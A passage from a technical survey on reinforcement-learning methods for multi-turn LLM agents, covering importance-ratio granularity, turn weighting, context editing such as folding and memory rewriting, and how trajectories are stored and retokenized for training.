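Chen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using a method called LOOP. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in AppWorld, where an agent writes Python code to operate nine simulated apps with 457 functions. In a typical task, the agent reads text messages to find out how much the user owes two friends, then pays them. The training set had only 72 tasks, and the reward was the fraction of unit tests passed.

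LOOP generates six attempts at each task. The advantage of an attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the other five, and every token in the attempt receives it. Credit was therefore the same in all three versions of the method, which differed only in the unit for importance ratios and clipping:

| Unit of the ratio | Normal test tasks (% solved) | Challenge test tasks (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
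| Token | 71.3 | 45.7 |
| Turn | 64.1 | 40.8 |
| Trajectory | 53.3 | 27.7 |

The untrained model solved 39.2 percent of the normal tasks and 21.0 percent of the challenge tasks. Chen and colleagues found that training with per-turn or per-trajectory ratios was unstable and that these ratios often hit the clipping limit. The per-trajectory version did worse than a method that made only one update per batch and needed no ratio. That method solved 57.2 percent of the normal tasks.

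Each result comes from evaluating one trained model five times, so it does not show how much a second training run would have differed. On a stricter measure, which requires the agent to solve every variant of a scenario, the token and turn versions scored almost the same on the challenge tasks, 26.6 and 26.5 percent.

LOOP's turn and trajectory ratios compare the probabilities of whole turns or trajectories, so they are exact products of token ratios. Wang and colleagues also found the product worse than token ratios, which is the only comparison the two experiments share. LOOP did not test a ratio corrected for length, so its results count against the exact product but not against every limit on a whole turn.

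Frequent clipping doesn't always mean that training is unstable. Li and colleagues found that Turn-PPO trained more steadily than token-level PPO in Sokoban, even though it clipped far more tokens. They argue that dropping a whole turn after a large shift avoids unstable updates.

Hou and colleagues kept token ratios and changed the clipping rule. Ordinary PPO clips a token only when the update would move its ratio further from 1 in the direction the advantage favors. Suppose a token from a failed attempt has become ten times as likely since the model wrote it. Its advantage is negative and its ratio is 10, so PPO keeps it and pushes it down with ten times the usual weight. Hou and colleagues remove any token whose ratio falls outside the interval on either side, whatever its advantage:

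$$f(\rho) = \begin{cases}\rho & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}} < \rho < 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The update then weights each token's advantage by $f(\rho)$. The interval was wide, from 0.7 to 6 for math problems with a Python tool and from 0.2 to 4 for coding. The denominator of the ratio is the probability recorded when the model generated the token. Using the recorded probability avoids storing every earlier version of the model, which would be impractical when a trajectory can span several versions.

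With this rule, the method trained stably for about 1,000 steps. VAPO, a PPO-based method with ordinary clipping, clipped almost no tokens and collapsed after about 90 steps. The mask also helped GRPO, which scored 93.5 percent on AIME 2025 with the mask, compared with 84.2 percent without it before training collapsed. On SWE-bench Verified, where the agent had up to 300 turns, the starting model solved 23.0 percent of tasks, GRPO with the mask solved 27.0 percent, and the full method solved 29.8 percent. Developers have since used the method to train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion parameters.

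Token limits can therefore remain stable in long, asynchronous agent training, even though the theory of cumulative ratios gives reason to expect instability. Hou and colleagues did not compare their mask with a turn-level ratio, and their experiments with whole turns tested only ways to estimate values and advantages. Two other experiments compared a length-corrected turn ratio directly with token ratios, and the turn ratio did better in both. Wang and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter search agent with each kind of ratio, and its success rate and gradient were more stable with the geometric mean of the token ratios in each turn.

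### A proof of convergence for turn-by-turn updates

Hu and colleagues ask which combinations of advantage and update are guaranteed to improve the policy. They find that token-level PPO has this guarantee in multi-turn tasks if its critic is perfect. GRPO has no such guarantee, and GSPO has it only in single-turn tasks and only if the advantage is not divided by the standard deviation.

GRPO has difficulty because its baseline is the average success rate for the task, even late in an attempt, when the chance of success may be very different. Suppose the average is 0.5 but the agent has a 90 percent chance of success before its last turn. GRPO gives that turn an advantage of 0.5 if the attempt succeeds and −0.5 if it fails, but the correct values are 0.1 and −0.9. In the plain policy gradient, this error cancels on average because it is the same for every action the agent could take. With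 clipping, it no longer cancels, because clipping depends on the sign of the advantage and on the probability ratio.

Their own method, SeeUPO, treats each turn as if a separate agent took it. After collecting a batch, it updates the policy on the last turn first and works backward to the first turn. Let $M_{N+1}$ be the attempt's reward minus the group average. The update for turn $n$ uses $M_{n+1}$ as its advantage, and the method then computes

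$$M_n = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_n\mid h_n)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_n\mid h_n)}\,M_{n+1}.$$

If the update has made a later turn more likely, the method gives the attempt more weight when it updates the earlier turns. This lets each turn adapt to the improved policy for the turns that follow.

Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure converges to the best possible policy under the following assumptions:

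- Rewards are bounded, and the advantages are accurate.
- Each update finds the best policy within a suitable neighborhood of the old one.
- Each turn has its own policy.
- The initial task and the agent's actions determine the reward, with no separate state transitions.

The last two assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice. A language model uses the same parameters for every turn, so an update for turn 1 also changes the policy for turn 20. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that a large model has enough capacity to behave differently at different turns, but this argument is not part of the proof. The model without state transitions can describe a tool that always returns the same result for the same actions, but not a search engine or a remote service that responds unpredictably.

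The experiments nevertheless favored SeeUPO. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with it solved an average of 63.6 percent of AppWorld tasks, compared with 40.4 percent for GRPO, 35.1 percent for PPO and 32.9 percent for GSPO. Each SeeUPO training step took about 1.5 times as long. Updating the turns in their natural order instead of backward lowered the result to 56.1 percent, and updating them in random order lowered it to 33.3 percent, as the argument for working backward would suggest.

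The guarantee was also a poor guide to whether to normalize the advantages. Without normalization, SeeUPO satisfies the theory but solved only 39.9 percent of the tasks. Dividing by each group's standard deviation breaks the guarantee, but that version solved 62.4 percent. The final method normalizes over the whole batch, which preserves the guarantee according to Hu and colleagues.

The comparison may also have disadvantaged GSPO, because all the methods used a clipping interval of 0.2. That is so wide for GSPO's geometric mean that clipping would rarely have taken effect. GSPO did worse than GRPO on AppWorld with both models that Hu and colleagues trained, but better on BFCL v4, a function-calling benchmark.

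### How much a long turn counts

A method also has to decide how much weight each turn has in the loss. If the loss averages over tokens, a long turn contributes more terms than a short one. Suppose an agent reasons for 900 tokens in one turn and uses 100 tokens in the next to make the tool call that solves the task. Before any clipping, the total weight of the tokens in each turn depends on the rule:

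| Weighting rule | 900-token turn | 100-token turn |
|---|---|---|
| Every token counts equally | 90% | 10% |
| Each token's weight is divided by the square root of the turn's length | 75% | 25% |
| Every turn counts equally | 50% | 50% |

The exact policy gradient follows the first rule, but if a long turn's outcome depended on only a few of its tokens, the others may add more noise than information.

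Averaging within each trajectory creates a different distortion. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, write objectives that divide by the number of tokens in the trajectory. If two failed attempts have the same advantage but one has 5,000 generated tokens and the other has 20,000, each token in the longer attempt receives a quarter of the penalty that each token in the shorter one does. Dividing by the same constant for every trajectory would avoid this and leave the direction of the gradient unchanged.

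A turn-level ratio can leave the balance between turns unchanged. SO-PPO divides by turn length when it computes the ratio, but its loss then sums one term per token, so the two effects cancel. When all tokens in a turn have the same advantage, a 900-token turn still has nine times the total weight of a 100-token turn.

CAPO's loss has one term per turn, so the form of the ratio also determines the weighting. Its gradient for a turn is

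$$\frac{w_n \hat A_n}{\sqrt{L_n}}\sum_{i=1}^{L_n}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{n,i}\mid h_n,a_{n,<i}),$$

which corresponds to the middle row of the table. By the same calculation, the exact product gives every token equal weight, and the geometric mean gives every turn equal weight. Wang and colleagues' comparison of ratio forms therefore changed the clipping and the weighting of long turns together. Some of the square root's advantage over the other forms may come from the weighting, which a developer could change without using a turn-level ratio at all.

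## What happens when the agent edits its own context?

In the token-level MDP, the next state is the old text plus one token. A tool result also adds text at the end and leaves the earlier text unchanged. Over a long task, the text can exceed the model's context window, and models often use a very long context poorly even when it fits. Many agents therefore shorten or rewrite their context as they work.

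Suppose the coding agent has finished 10 turns, so its context holds 20,000 tokens after the prompt. It then replaces the first eight turns with a 400-token summary, which leaves 4,400 tokens. Appending tokens to the old context could never produce the new one, so the token-level transition rule doesn't describe this step.

### A function that builds the next context

A more general rule uses a state-construction function $F$, which takes the old context, the turn and the observation and returns the new context:

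$$c_{n+1} = F(c_n, a_n, o_{n+1}).$$

For an agent that never edits, $F$ simply joins the three together. Pan, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *ContextPilot*, define a similar function for agents that edit their contexts with tools. The common edits differ in who decides and in what remains:

| Edit | Who decides | What the next context contains |
|---|---|---|
| Observation masking | Software, by a fixed rule | Placeholders instead of old tool results |
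| Folding a subtask | The model | The subtask's closing message instead of its turns |
| Compressing a span | The model | A summary instead of the chosen turns |
| Rewriting a memory | The model, often after every turn | The new memory and the latest exchange |
| Archiving | The model | A short label, with the original text stored elsewhere |

These edits take effect only between turns. While the model writes a turn, its context still grows one token at a time, and the state before token $i$ is $(c_n, a_{n,<i})$. Context editing breaks the simplest token-level transition rule, in which the context changes only by concatenation. A developer can still treat each token, rather than the whole turn, as an action by using $F$ instead of concatenation when the turn ends.

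An edited context may leave out something that matters later, so it may not be a complete state by itself. The process remains Markov if the state includes the full history as well as the context, but the policy conditions only on $c_n$.

With one undiscounted reward at the end, the policy gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{i=1}^{L_n}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_{n,i}\mid c_n,a_{n,<i})\Big].$$

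This is the earlier formula with the context in place of the history. The formula has no term for $F$, the software that assembles the context, because $F$ does not depend on the model's parameters. If the model writes a summary, the summary's tokens are part of a turn and have their own terms in the sum.

### Edits made by surrounding software

Observation masking removes old tool results but keeps the model's reasoning and tool calls. It differs from the loss mask, which leaves observations in the context and only excludes them from the update. With a window of $M$ turns, the observation that followed turn $i$ appears at the start of turn $n$ as

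$$\tilde o_{i+1} = \begin{cases} \text{a placeholder} & \text{if } i < n-M,\\ o_{i+1} & \text{if } i \ge n-M.\end{cases}$$

With a window of 10, the coding agent would begin turn 20 with 24,500 tokens and nine short placeholders instead of 38,000 tokens. From turn 12 on, a placeholder would replace one more observation before each turn.

Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity Trap*, compared this rule with summaries written by a language model. They used a coding agent called SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. In preliminary tests, observations made up about 84 percent of the tokens in an average turn. Each cell below gives the share of tasks solved and the average cost per task:

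| Model | Full history | Observation masking | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0%, $1.12 | 15.0%, $0.55 | 16.0%, $0.50 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 23.0%, $0.51 | 24.6%, $0.46 | 24.8%, $0.51 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4%, $1.29 | 54.8%, $0.61 | 53.8%, $0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8%, $0.41 | 35.6%, $0.18 | 36.0%, $0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 40.4%, $0.56 | 36.4%, $0.24 | 31.4%, $0.25 |

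Masking roughly halved the cost in four of the five configurations and was about as accurate as summarizing. But the thinking version of Gemini solved significantly fewer tasks with either masking or summarizing than with its full history.

Lindenbauer and colleagues didn't train the models, but the rule would be easy to include in training. It involves no choices that need credit, so the program only has to reproduce the masked context for each turn. The same is true of summaries from a separate model, as long as that model stays fixed during training.

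### Edits the model chooses

When the model decides what to remove from its context, the edit is an action, and its effects may come much later. Deleting an error message does no harm until the agent needs it again. By then the agent may have taken 10 more turns, and a mistake in one of them may look like the cause of the failure.

The model may also lack the information it needs to edit well. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) asked four models to estimate how many tokens their contexts held, and the median errors ranged from 43 to 84 percent. Their system, VISTA, divides the context into labeled blocks and adds a dashboard that lists the remaining token budget and each block's size, age and status. The agent can archive a block and later read back the exact text.

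Without any training, VISTA raised the share of tasks Gemini-3-Flash solved on LOCA-Bench, a set of 75 long office-style tasks, from 22.7 percent as an ordinary agent to 50.7 percent. The model solved 45.3 percent when it could not recover archived text. It solved 37.3 percent without the dashboard, although it could still archive and recover text. With the dashboard, it archived blocks 69 times and recovered them 105 times, but without it, the model archived blocks 255 times and recovered them only 57 times.

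These results suggest that some failures blamed on poor credit assignment happen because the state lacks information the model needs. For example, a model that can't tell which block is large has to learn to guess. The consequences of removing the wrong block also depend on whether the model can recover it. Restoring an archived block takes an extra turn, while deleting it may lose the information for good.

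Training still helped. On BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent searches a fixed collection of documents to answer difficult questions, untrained Qwen3-8B scored 13.3 percent without VISTA and 20.0 percent with it. The model scored 27.3 percent after GRPO with context tools but no dashboard, and 31.3 percent after reinforcement learning with VISTA. When the training tasks came from GAIA, a different benchmark, the trained models scored 17.3 and 21.3 percent, so the untrained model with VISTA did better than the one trained without the dashboard.

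### Training on the context the model saw

A model that edits its own context acts on the edited version, not on the complete raw transcript that a program keeps when it logs every turn. Xu and colleagues warn that an update computed from the raw transcript "would train a different policy."

Suppose the coding agent has folded away the contents of a file and now needs them again. Given its short context, it reopens the file with probability 0.40. Given the raw transcript, where the contents are still visible, the same model would reopen the file with probability 0.05. If the program divides the second probability by the first, the importance ratio is 0.125 before any training.

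Computing both probabilities from the raw transcript would bring the ratio back to 1 but would not fix the gradient. If the attempt succeeded, the update would make the model more likely to reopen files it can already see. Some of this learning might carry over to the short context, because the model uses the same parameters for both, but the policy gradient formula no longer guarantees an improvement there.

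*Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents FoldGRPO, which avoids this mismatch. The agent has two tools for managing its context. Calling "branch" starts a subtask, such as exploring a repository, and calling "return" ends it with a message about the outcome. The software then removes the subtask's intermediate turns from the main thread and keeps the message.

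For each token the model wrote, FoldGRPO computes the ratio

$$\rho_{n,i} = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_{n,i}\mid c_n,a_{n,<i})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_{n,i}\mid c_n,a_{n,<i})},$$

where $c_n$ is the folded context at that point. A token inside a subtask still has the subtask's earlier turns in its context, while a token written after the return has only the closing message. FoldGRPO clips each token's ratio separately, so it is a token-level method with an edited state.

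It also changes the advantage. If $Q_{n,i}$ is a penalty for poor context management and $R_j$ is the final reward of attempt $j$, which is 0 or 1, the token's advantage is

$$\hat A_{n,i} = \frac{\operatorname{clip}(R_j+Q_{n,i},0,1)-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

The penalties are as follows:

- When the main thread fills more than half of the context limit, its tokens receive −1, except in turns that start a subtask.
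- If another model judges that a subtask went beyond its instructions, all the subtask's tokens receive −0.2.
- Tokens in a turn with a failed tool call receive −1.

Because of the clipping, these penalties affect only successful attempts. If half of a group succeeds, a penalty of −1 lowers a token's advantage in a successful attempt from 1 to −1. In a failed attempt, the reward is already 0, so the penalty changes nothing.

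Sun and colleagues trained Seed-OSS-36B, a 36-billion-parameter model. The agents that edited their contexts could see at most 32,000 tokens at once, while the full-history agent could see 327,000:

| Agent and training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, GRPO | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Summaries when the context fills up, GRPO | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, no reinforcement learning | 42.0% | 49.2% |
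| Folding, GRPO | 56.7% | 56.4% |
| Folding, FoldGRPO | 62.0% | 58.0% |

The main result is that a folding agent matched or exceeded the full-history agent with a context about a tenth as long. The evidence for the penalties is weaker, because the difference between GRPO and FoldGRPO was only eight of the 150 BrowseComp-Plus test questions and eight of the 500 coding tasks.

The penalties had a much clearer effect on behavior. On BrowseComp-Plus, the main thread averaged about 22,300 tokens after GRPO and 7,800 after FoldGRPO. The share of attempts that finished within the limit rose from 74 to 94 percent.

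### Splitting a trajectory at its edits

Another way to preserve the right contexts is to cut the trajectory whenever an edit changes earlier text. Pan and colleagues explain that $M$ edits produce $M+1$ snapshots. Each snapshot is a piece of text that grows normally until the next edit. For example, two edits produce one snapshot from before the first edit, one from between the edits and one from after the second.

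Successive snapshots often repeat text because an edit may leave many earlier turns unchanged. The program therefore excludes from the loss any output that appeared in an earlier snapshot. Without this step, a tool call that remained through five edits could contribute to the update six times.

Splitting at every context change can produce many snapshots. With observation masking and a window of 10, the coding agent's context changes before each of turns 12 through 20. Splitting at these nine changes would produce 10 snapshots, even though the model chose none of the changes.

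ContextPilot also uses the snapshots to assign credit. It starts with eight complete attempts per question, each with at most eight snapshots. It then fills a pool of 128 snapshots by sampling new continuations around selected context-management actions. It favors actions that changed the context's length by a large fraction or were followed by greater uncertainty about the model's next tokens.

The reward for an intermediate snapshot $S$ is the average over all sampled attempts that pass through it:

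$$R(S)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T(S)|}\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal T(S)}R(\tau).$$

If three of four continuations succeed, the snapshot gets a reward of 0.75. An ordinary method would give it 1 or 0, depending on which continuation it sampled. Pan and colleagues show that averaging $k$ independent continuations from the same snapshot divides the variance by $k$. Like PROVER, the method must be able to restart from the middle of an attempt.

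They tested each part on four benchmarks that require finding answers in long texts. The average scores were:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 65.78 | 54.74 |
| GRPO with the attempt's reward | 66.84 | 57.15 |
| Add continuations where uncertainty rises | 66.84 | 58.99 |
| Also consider changes in context length | 67.37 | 59.35 |
| Also average rewards over continuations | 69.40 | 60.96 |

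Averaging the rewards added 2.0 points for Qwen and 1.6 for Gemma, more than choosing the branching points by context length did. This is fairly direct evidence that better credit assignment helped, since the previous step already included the extra continuations.

*SWE-MeM* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to coding agents. Its compression tool lets the model choose a span of consecutive turns, replace it with a summary, and note the remaining work. After each compression, the program starts a new piece of the trajectory, using exactly the shortened text the agent saw.

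Every piece receives the attempt's GRPO advantage, but a mask removes certain turns from the update. In successful attempts, it removes turns with invalid tool calls and turns with compressions that cut too much, cut too little, came too late or summarized the wrong turns. If an attempt fails because the context overflowed without any compression, the update penalizes only the turns near the limit where the agent should have compressed, so that the failure doesn't discourage useful early work.

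With a 32,000-token context, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved 5.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified before training, 41.6 percent after supervised training and 43.4 percent after reinforcement learning. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B solved 38.6, 58.8 and 60.2 percent at the same stages. Reinforcement learning added only nine solved tasks for the smaller model and seven for the larger.

The tool itself accounted for much of the larger model's gain. When a separate proprietary model chose and wrote the compressions, the untrained 30-billion-parameter model solved 58.4 percent.

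### Extra weight for heavily edited attempts

Splitting a trajectory into pieces leaves the gradient unchanged if each generated token appears once in the loss, with its original context and the same weight. But many programs average the loss within each training sample, and a trajectory split into more pieces contributes more samples.

Suppose one attempt generates 10,000 tokens without an edit, while another makes four edits and generates 4,000 tokens in each of its five pieces. Before advantages and clipping, their shares of the update are:

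| Weighting rule | No edits | Four edits |
|---|---|---|
| Every piece counts equally | 17% | 83% |
| Every token counts equally | 33% | 67% |
| Every attempt counts equally | 50% | 50% |

FoldGRPO divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally and edits add no weight of their own. Gao and colleagues average over all the tokens in each attempt and then over attempts, so every attempt counts equally. This stops heavily split attempts from dominating, but gives each token in a longer attempt less weight than the exact gradient would. In their ablation, the full method beat ordinary GRPO at both model sizes, but that method changed both the averaging and the masks.

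ContextPilot treats each snapshot as an independent sample. If the program averages the loss within each snapshot, attempts with more edits receive extra weight. The number of snapshots also affects the baseline. Suppose four successful attempts have two snapshots each and four failed ones have eight each. The mean reward over snapshots is 0.2, even though half of the attempts succeeded. Each successful snapshot gets an advantage of 2 and each failed one gets −0.5. Counting attempts equally would give 1 and −1. Pan and colleagues don't test how much this matters.

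### Do self-written summaries break the rules of reinforcement learning?

Shao, Miao and colleagues (2025) argue in *FoldAct* that summaries differ fundamentally from ordinary actions. A summary becomes part of what the model sees next, so updating the model changes its future observations. They conclude that this makes the observations non-stationary, violating a core assumption of reinforcement learning.

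Reinforcement learning requires the probability of each next state, given the current state and action, to stay fixed as the agent learns. This holds when an agent summarizes its own context, if the summary is treated as an action and the context as part of the state. Once the model has written a particular summary, the software builds the same context from it before and after a training update. The update may change which summaries the model writes, and therefore which contexts it sees, but the agent doesn't have to keep visiting the same states. A coding agent that learns to open different files also sees different text.

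Shao and colleagues also argue that the average importance ratio differs between the old and new distributions of contexts. But if the old policy chose the actions, as in PPO, the ratio averages 1 in every context, so changing how often each context occurs can't change the overall average.

The objection is correct for one kind of program, in which the model being trained also writes the summaries but the loss mask excludes them as if they had come from a tool. For the remaining actions, the environment then changes with every update, and the gradient lacks the terms for the summary tokens. Including those tokens in the update solves this problem.

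When training uses old data, a token ratio doesn't correct for how an update changes the contexts the model is likely to reach. This is also true for tool calls, but the error could be worse for summaries, since one poor summary changes the input for every later turn. Shao and colleagues don't compare the two cases.

Their remedy is a consistency loss, which encourages the model to give its tokens similar probabilities under the short context and the full history. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using search. Training remained stable with the consistency loss. Without it, the model began producing long, repetitive text after step 50, and training collapsed at step 173.

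The collapse shows that the loss can help, but not that non-stationarity caused the problem. FoldAct multiplies the ratios of all the summary tokens in a turn and does the same for the other tokens. The comparisons of ratios showed that such exact products can make training unstable by themselves.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. On HotpotQA, the share of answers that matched exactly rose from 26.7 to 29.5 percent, but on PopQA it fell from 29.2 to 29.0 percent. The consistency loss also raised the time per training step from about 98 to 934 seconds.

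The loss can also discourage sensible behavior. An agent that has replaced a file with a summary should be more likely to reopen the file than an agent that can still see it. The loss pushes the two policies to agree, which reduces this difference, although it may still help when the summary keeps everything the next turn needs.

### Credit for summaries and memories

With GRPO, a summary can receive credit for a success many turns later because every token in the attempt gets the same advantage. This remains true after splitting the attempt into pieces, as long as each piece keeps the final reward. But this credit is as noisy for a summary as for any other turn.

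Shao and colleagues focus on the small number of summary tokens. If these make up 10 percent of a turn, they contribute about 10 percent of the terms in its gradient. FoldAct therefore computes separate losses and advantages for summary tokens and the rest, then adds the two losses. A summary gets a reward of 0.2 if the agent used it and the task succeeded, and a penalty of 0.2 if the model wrote it before having any information to summarize.

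The exact gradient already gives the summary tokens their correct weight, so the separate loss is useful only for strengthening a weak signal. Every summary used in a successful attempt gets the same bonus, so the loss doesn't identify the good ones. The experiments do not test the separate losses on their own.

A more direct approach measures what the summary changed. *HiMPO* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that rewrite a short memory after every exchange. An agent can fail because a search returned false information, which the memory recorded accurately, or because the memory lost a key fact from a correct search result. The final reward is the same in both cases, although the memory caused only the second failure.

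HiMPO compares the new memory $m_t$ with the old one, $m_{t-1}$, while keeping the question and the latest exchange the same. If $z$ is the correct answer, the usefulness of the update is

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{|z|}\Big[\log\pi_{\text{old}}(z\mid m_t,\text{rest of context})-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(z\mid m_{t-1},\text{rest of context})\Big].$$

If the new memory doubles the average probability of each answer token, $\Delta_t$ is about 0.69. HiMPO then compares this number with those of other attempts at the same step. A second measure is how likely the memory's text becomes when the model is also given the correct answer. If the two measures agree, HiMPO gives the result more weight. It adds this credit to the attempt's GRPO advantage, but only for the memory tokens.

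Some memories become useful only later, so HiMPO also passes credit backward. If $A_t$ is the extra credit for one update, the final amount is

$$\tilde A_t = \alpha A_t + (1-\alpha)\tilde A_{t+1},$$

where $\alpha$ determines how much comes from the update itself. In successful attempts, HiMPO first removes any negative extra credit, so that it doesn't punish a memory that may have helped in a way the comparison missed.

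The ablation supports separate credit for memories. Yan and colleagues averaged the share of exactly correct answers over three question-answering tasks and three training runs:

| Credit for memory tokens | 4 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt's advantage only | 31.2% | 43.1% |
| Add the comparison of memories | 33.5% | 47.3% |
| Add the second measure | 35.7% | 48.1% |
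| Add backward credit and protection for successes | 37.1% | 49.8% |

On Local Wiki Search, where each task combines several questions, HiMPO got 31.6 percent of answers exactly right. MemPO, an earlier method that rewards the likelihood of the correct answer without comparing it with the previous memory, got 29.4 percent. SUPO, which trains summaries on the final outcome, got 26.4 percent. All three did poorly on BrowseComp-Plus, where HiMPO scored 10.8 percent, MemPO 7.0 and SUPO 7.8.

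Yan and colleagues also checked whether the credit matched the memories' effects. In 250 attempts, they replaced a new memory with the previous one and measured the change in F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the answer and the correct one. Undoing the update that received the most credit lowered the score by 0.030, compared with 0.011 for a random update and 0.003 for the one with the least credit. Credit was therefore somewhat related to an update's effect, but the correlation between the two across updates was only 0.16.

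The comparison can also miss an important fact that the new memory fails to copy from the latest observation. That observation is visible with both the old and the new memory, so the model can still find the answer there, and $\Delta_t$ may barely change. The loss matters only after the observation disappears, and by then the old and new memories may both lack the fact. HiMPO is better suited to detecting when an update drops something that an earlier memory had preserved.

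The method also needs a known answer to score. A coding task has many possible correct patches, and their probabilities may be a poor measure of whether a memory is useful. Yan and colleagues tested only search and question answering.

Whole attempts are also hard to compare when an agent's memory lasts over several sessions. By the third session, two attempts may have very different memories, so their rewards depend on what the agent stored earlier as well as what it does now. *Memory-R2* (2026) adds attempts that start from the same intermediate memory and compares their results, while still training on the outcome of the whole sequence. Like comparing turns from the same state, this separates the value of a decision from the advantage of a better starting point.

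## How should an interaction be recorded for training?

A program can train on the context the model saw only if it saved that context. Trajectories are stored between generation and the update, so the storage format limits which training methods a developer can apply exactly.

One common format is a single long sequence of tokens. *Agent Loop* (2025), part of the veRL framework's documentation, specifies three lists. The first holds the prompt's token IDs, which are the tokens' numbers in the vocabulary. The second holds the IDs of all later tokens, including tool results, and the third is the loss mask.

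The alternative is a list of turns. In Agent-R1, the framework that Cheng and colleagues built, each turn has its own record,

$$z_n = (c_n,\ a_n,\ o_{n+1},\ r_n,\ c_{n+1}),$$

which contains the context, the turn, the observation, the reward and the next context. Methods that use importance ratios also need each token's probability as recorded during generation, because of the mismatch between generation and training software that Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) describe in *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*.

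### Two turns, recorded both ways

Suppose an agent receives a 100-token task. In turn 1, it writes 40 tokens of reasoning and a 20-token command that runs a test. The tool returns 200 tokens, and the agent receives a reward of 0.1 for a command that works. The software then removes the reasoning from the context. In turn 2, the agent writes a 50-token edit that fixes the bug and receives a reward of 1.

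| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Context seen | Task (100 tokens) | Task, command and tool result (320 tokens) |
| Tokens generated, each with its probability | 60 | 50 |
| Observation | Tool result (200 tokens) | None |
| Reward | 0.1 | 1 |

The flat record has 100 prompt tokens followed by 310 others, a mask of 60 ones, 200 zeros and 50 ones, and a total reward of 1.1. The total doesn't show how much reward each turn earned. The mask shows where turn 1 ended, but only because nothing else has changed it. If the program also masks out turns with invalid tool calls, as SWE-MeM does, the mask no longer separates those turns from the observations around them.

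A developer can repair both of these losses by adding a list of turn numbers and a list of rewards. The missing context is harder to repair. In the flat record, 360 tokens precede turn 2, but the model's context at that turn contained only 320 of them. Training on this record would compute the probability of the edit given reasoning that was not in the context. Deleting the reasoning would make the record wrong for turn 1, because the reasoning was in the context when the model wrote the command. No single sequence of tokens is correct for both turns if each token is conditioned on all the tokens before it.

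A flat record is therefore adequate for an agent whose context only grows. *Step-level MDP*, a page of the Agent-R1 framework's documentation, treats this kind of context as a special case. With turn records, the trainer computes the probabilities of each turn's tokens from that turn's own context, so editing the context between turns causes no mismatch.

Storing turns separately doesn't require treating each turn as one action, since advantages can still vary from token to token. Cheng and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with four algorithms in this framework. GRPO did best on math, question answering and ALFWorld, and PPO did best on WebShop. The format therefore works with several algorithms, but the comparison did not include flat records.

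### Retokenization drift

Many agent programs exchange text with the model rather than token identifiers. A chat template joins the messages into one text with markers for each speaker, and a tokenizer splits that text into tokens. If the program stores only the text, the trainer has to tokenize it again later, and the resulting tokens may differ from the ones the model generated.

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that writes "having" as the two tokens "h" and "aving". Encoding the same word again may produce "hav" and "ing", because several token sequences can spell the same text and the tokenizer produces only one of them. If the attempt succeeded, training on the new tokens would make "hav" and "ing" more likely in that position, although the model generated neither.

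The number of tokens can change too. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026), an account of the Miles training framework, describes a model that writes the two tokens "Hel" and "lo", which the tokenizer turns into the single token "Hello". If the trainer matched the new tokens to the stored probabilities by position, every later token would be off by one.

vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by the Agent Lightning team on the blog of the vLLM generation engine, identifies two further causes. Software often converts a tool call into a structured object and then back into text, which can change its spacing. It may even correct a syntax error, and training then never penalizes the model for the mistake. Generation and training programs may also use different chat templates for the same model. Token-level importance ratios can't correct any of this, because they compare two probabilities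 of the same token.

The veRL developers found that applying the chat template to the finished conversation kept PPO from converging even in single-turn training, though they describe their conclusions as open to further investigation. Microsoft's *Serving LLMs under Agent-lightning* reports that two runs that encoded the text again were less stable and less accurate than training on stored identifiers, with all other settings equal. Neither account separates the effects of split words, altered tool calls and mismatched templates, so it is unclear which does the most damage.

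The remedy is to save the token identifiers when the model generates them and pass them to the trainer unchanged. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the identifiers of both the prompt and the response along with the text, so existing agents can keep working with text.

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) gives the rule that a program should never re-encode text it has decoded. The program decodes each turn to find the tool call but keeps the original tokens in a growing list, so only the tool result needs encoding. To get the result's tokens, the program encodes a short dummy conversation with and without the result and keeps the tokens that the result adds. This works if adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, which was true of 18 of the 19 chat templates that Hugging Face checked. A one-line change fixes the exception, Qwen3's template.

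Saving the token identifiers does not guarantee that the model reads the same ones in the next turn. If the agent sends its history back as text, the server may split a word differently, so the model might write "having" as "h" and "aving" in turn 1 but read it as "hav" and "ing" in turn 2. Turn records can store both versions. Some frameworks instead put the original tokens back into the history to get one continuous sequence. He et al. object that the trainer then evaluates turn 2 under a prompt the model didn't receive. The objection is correct in principle, but they don't measure how much the different split affects training. Miles avoids the discrepancy by keeping the token list on the server and adding only the new messages to it.

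### Reasoning that disappears between turns

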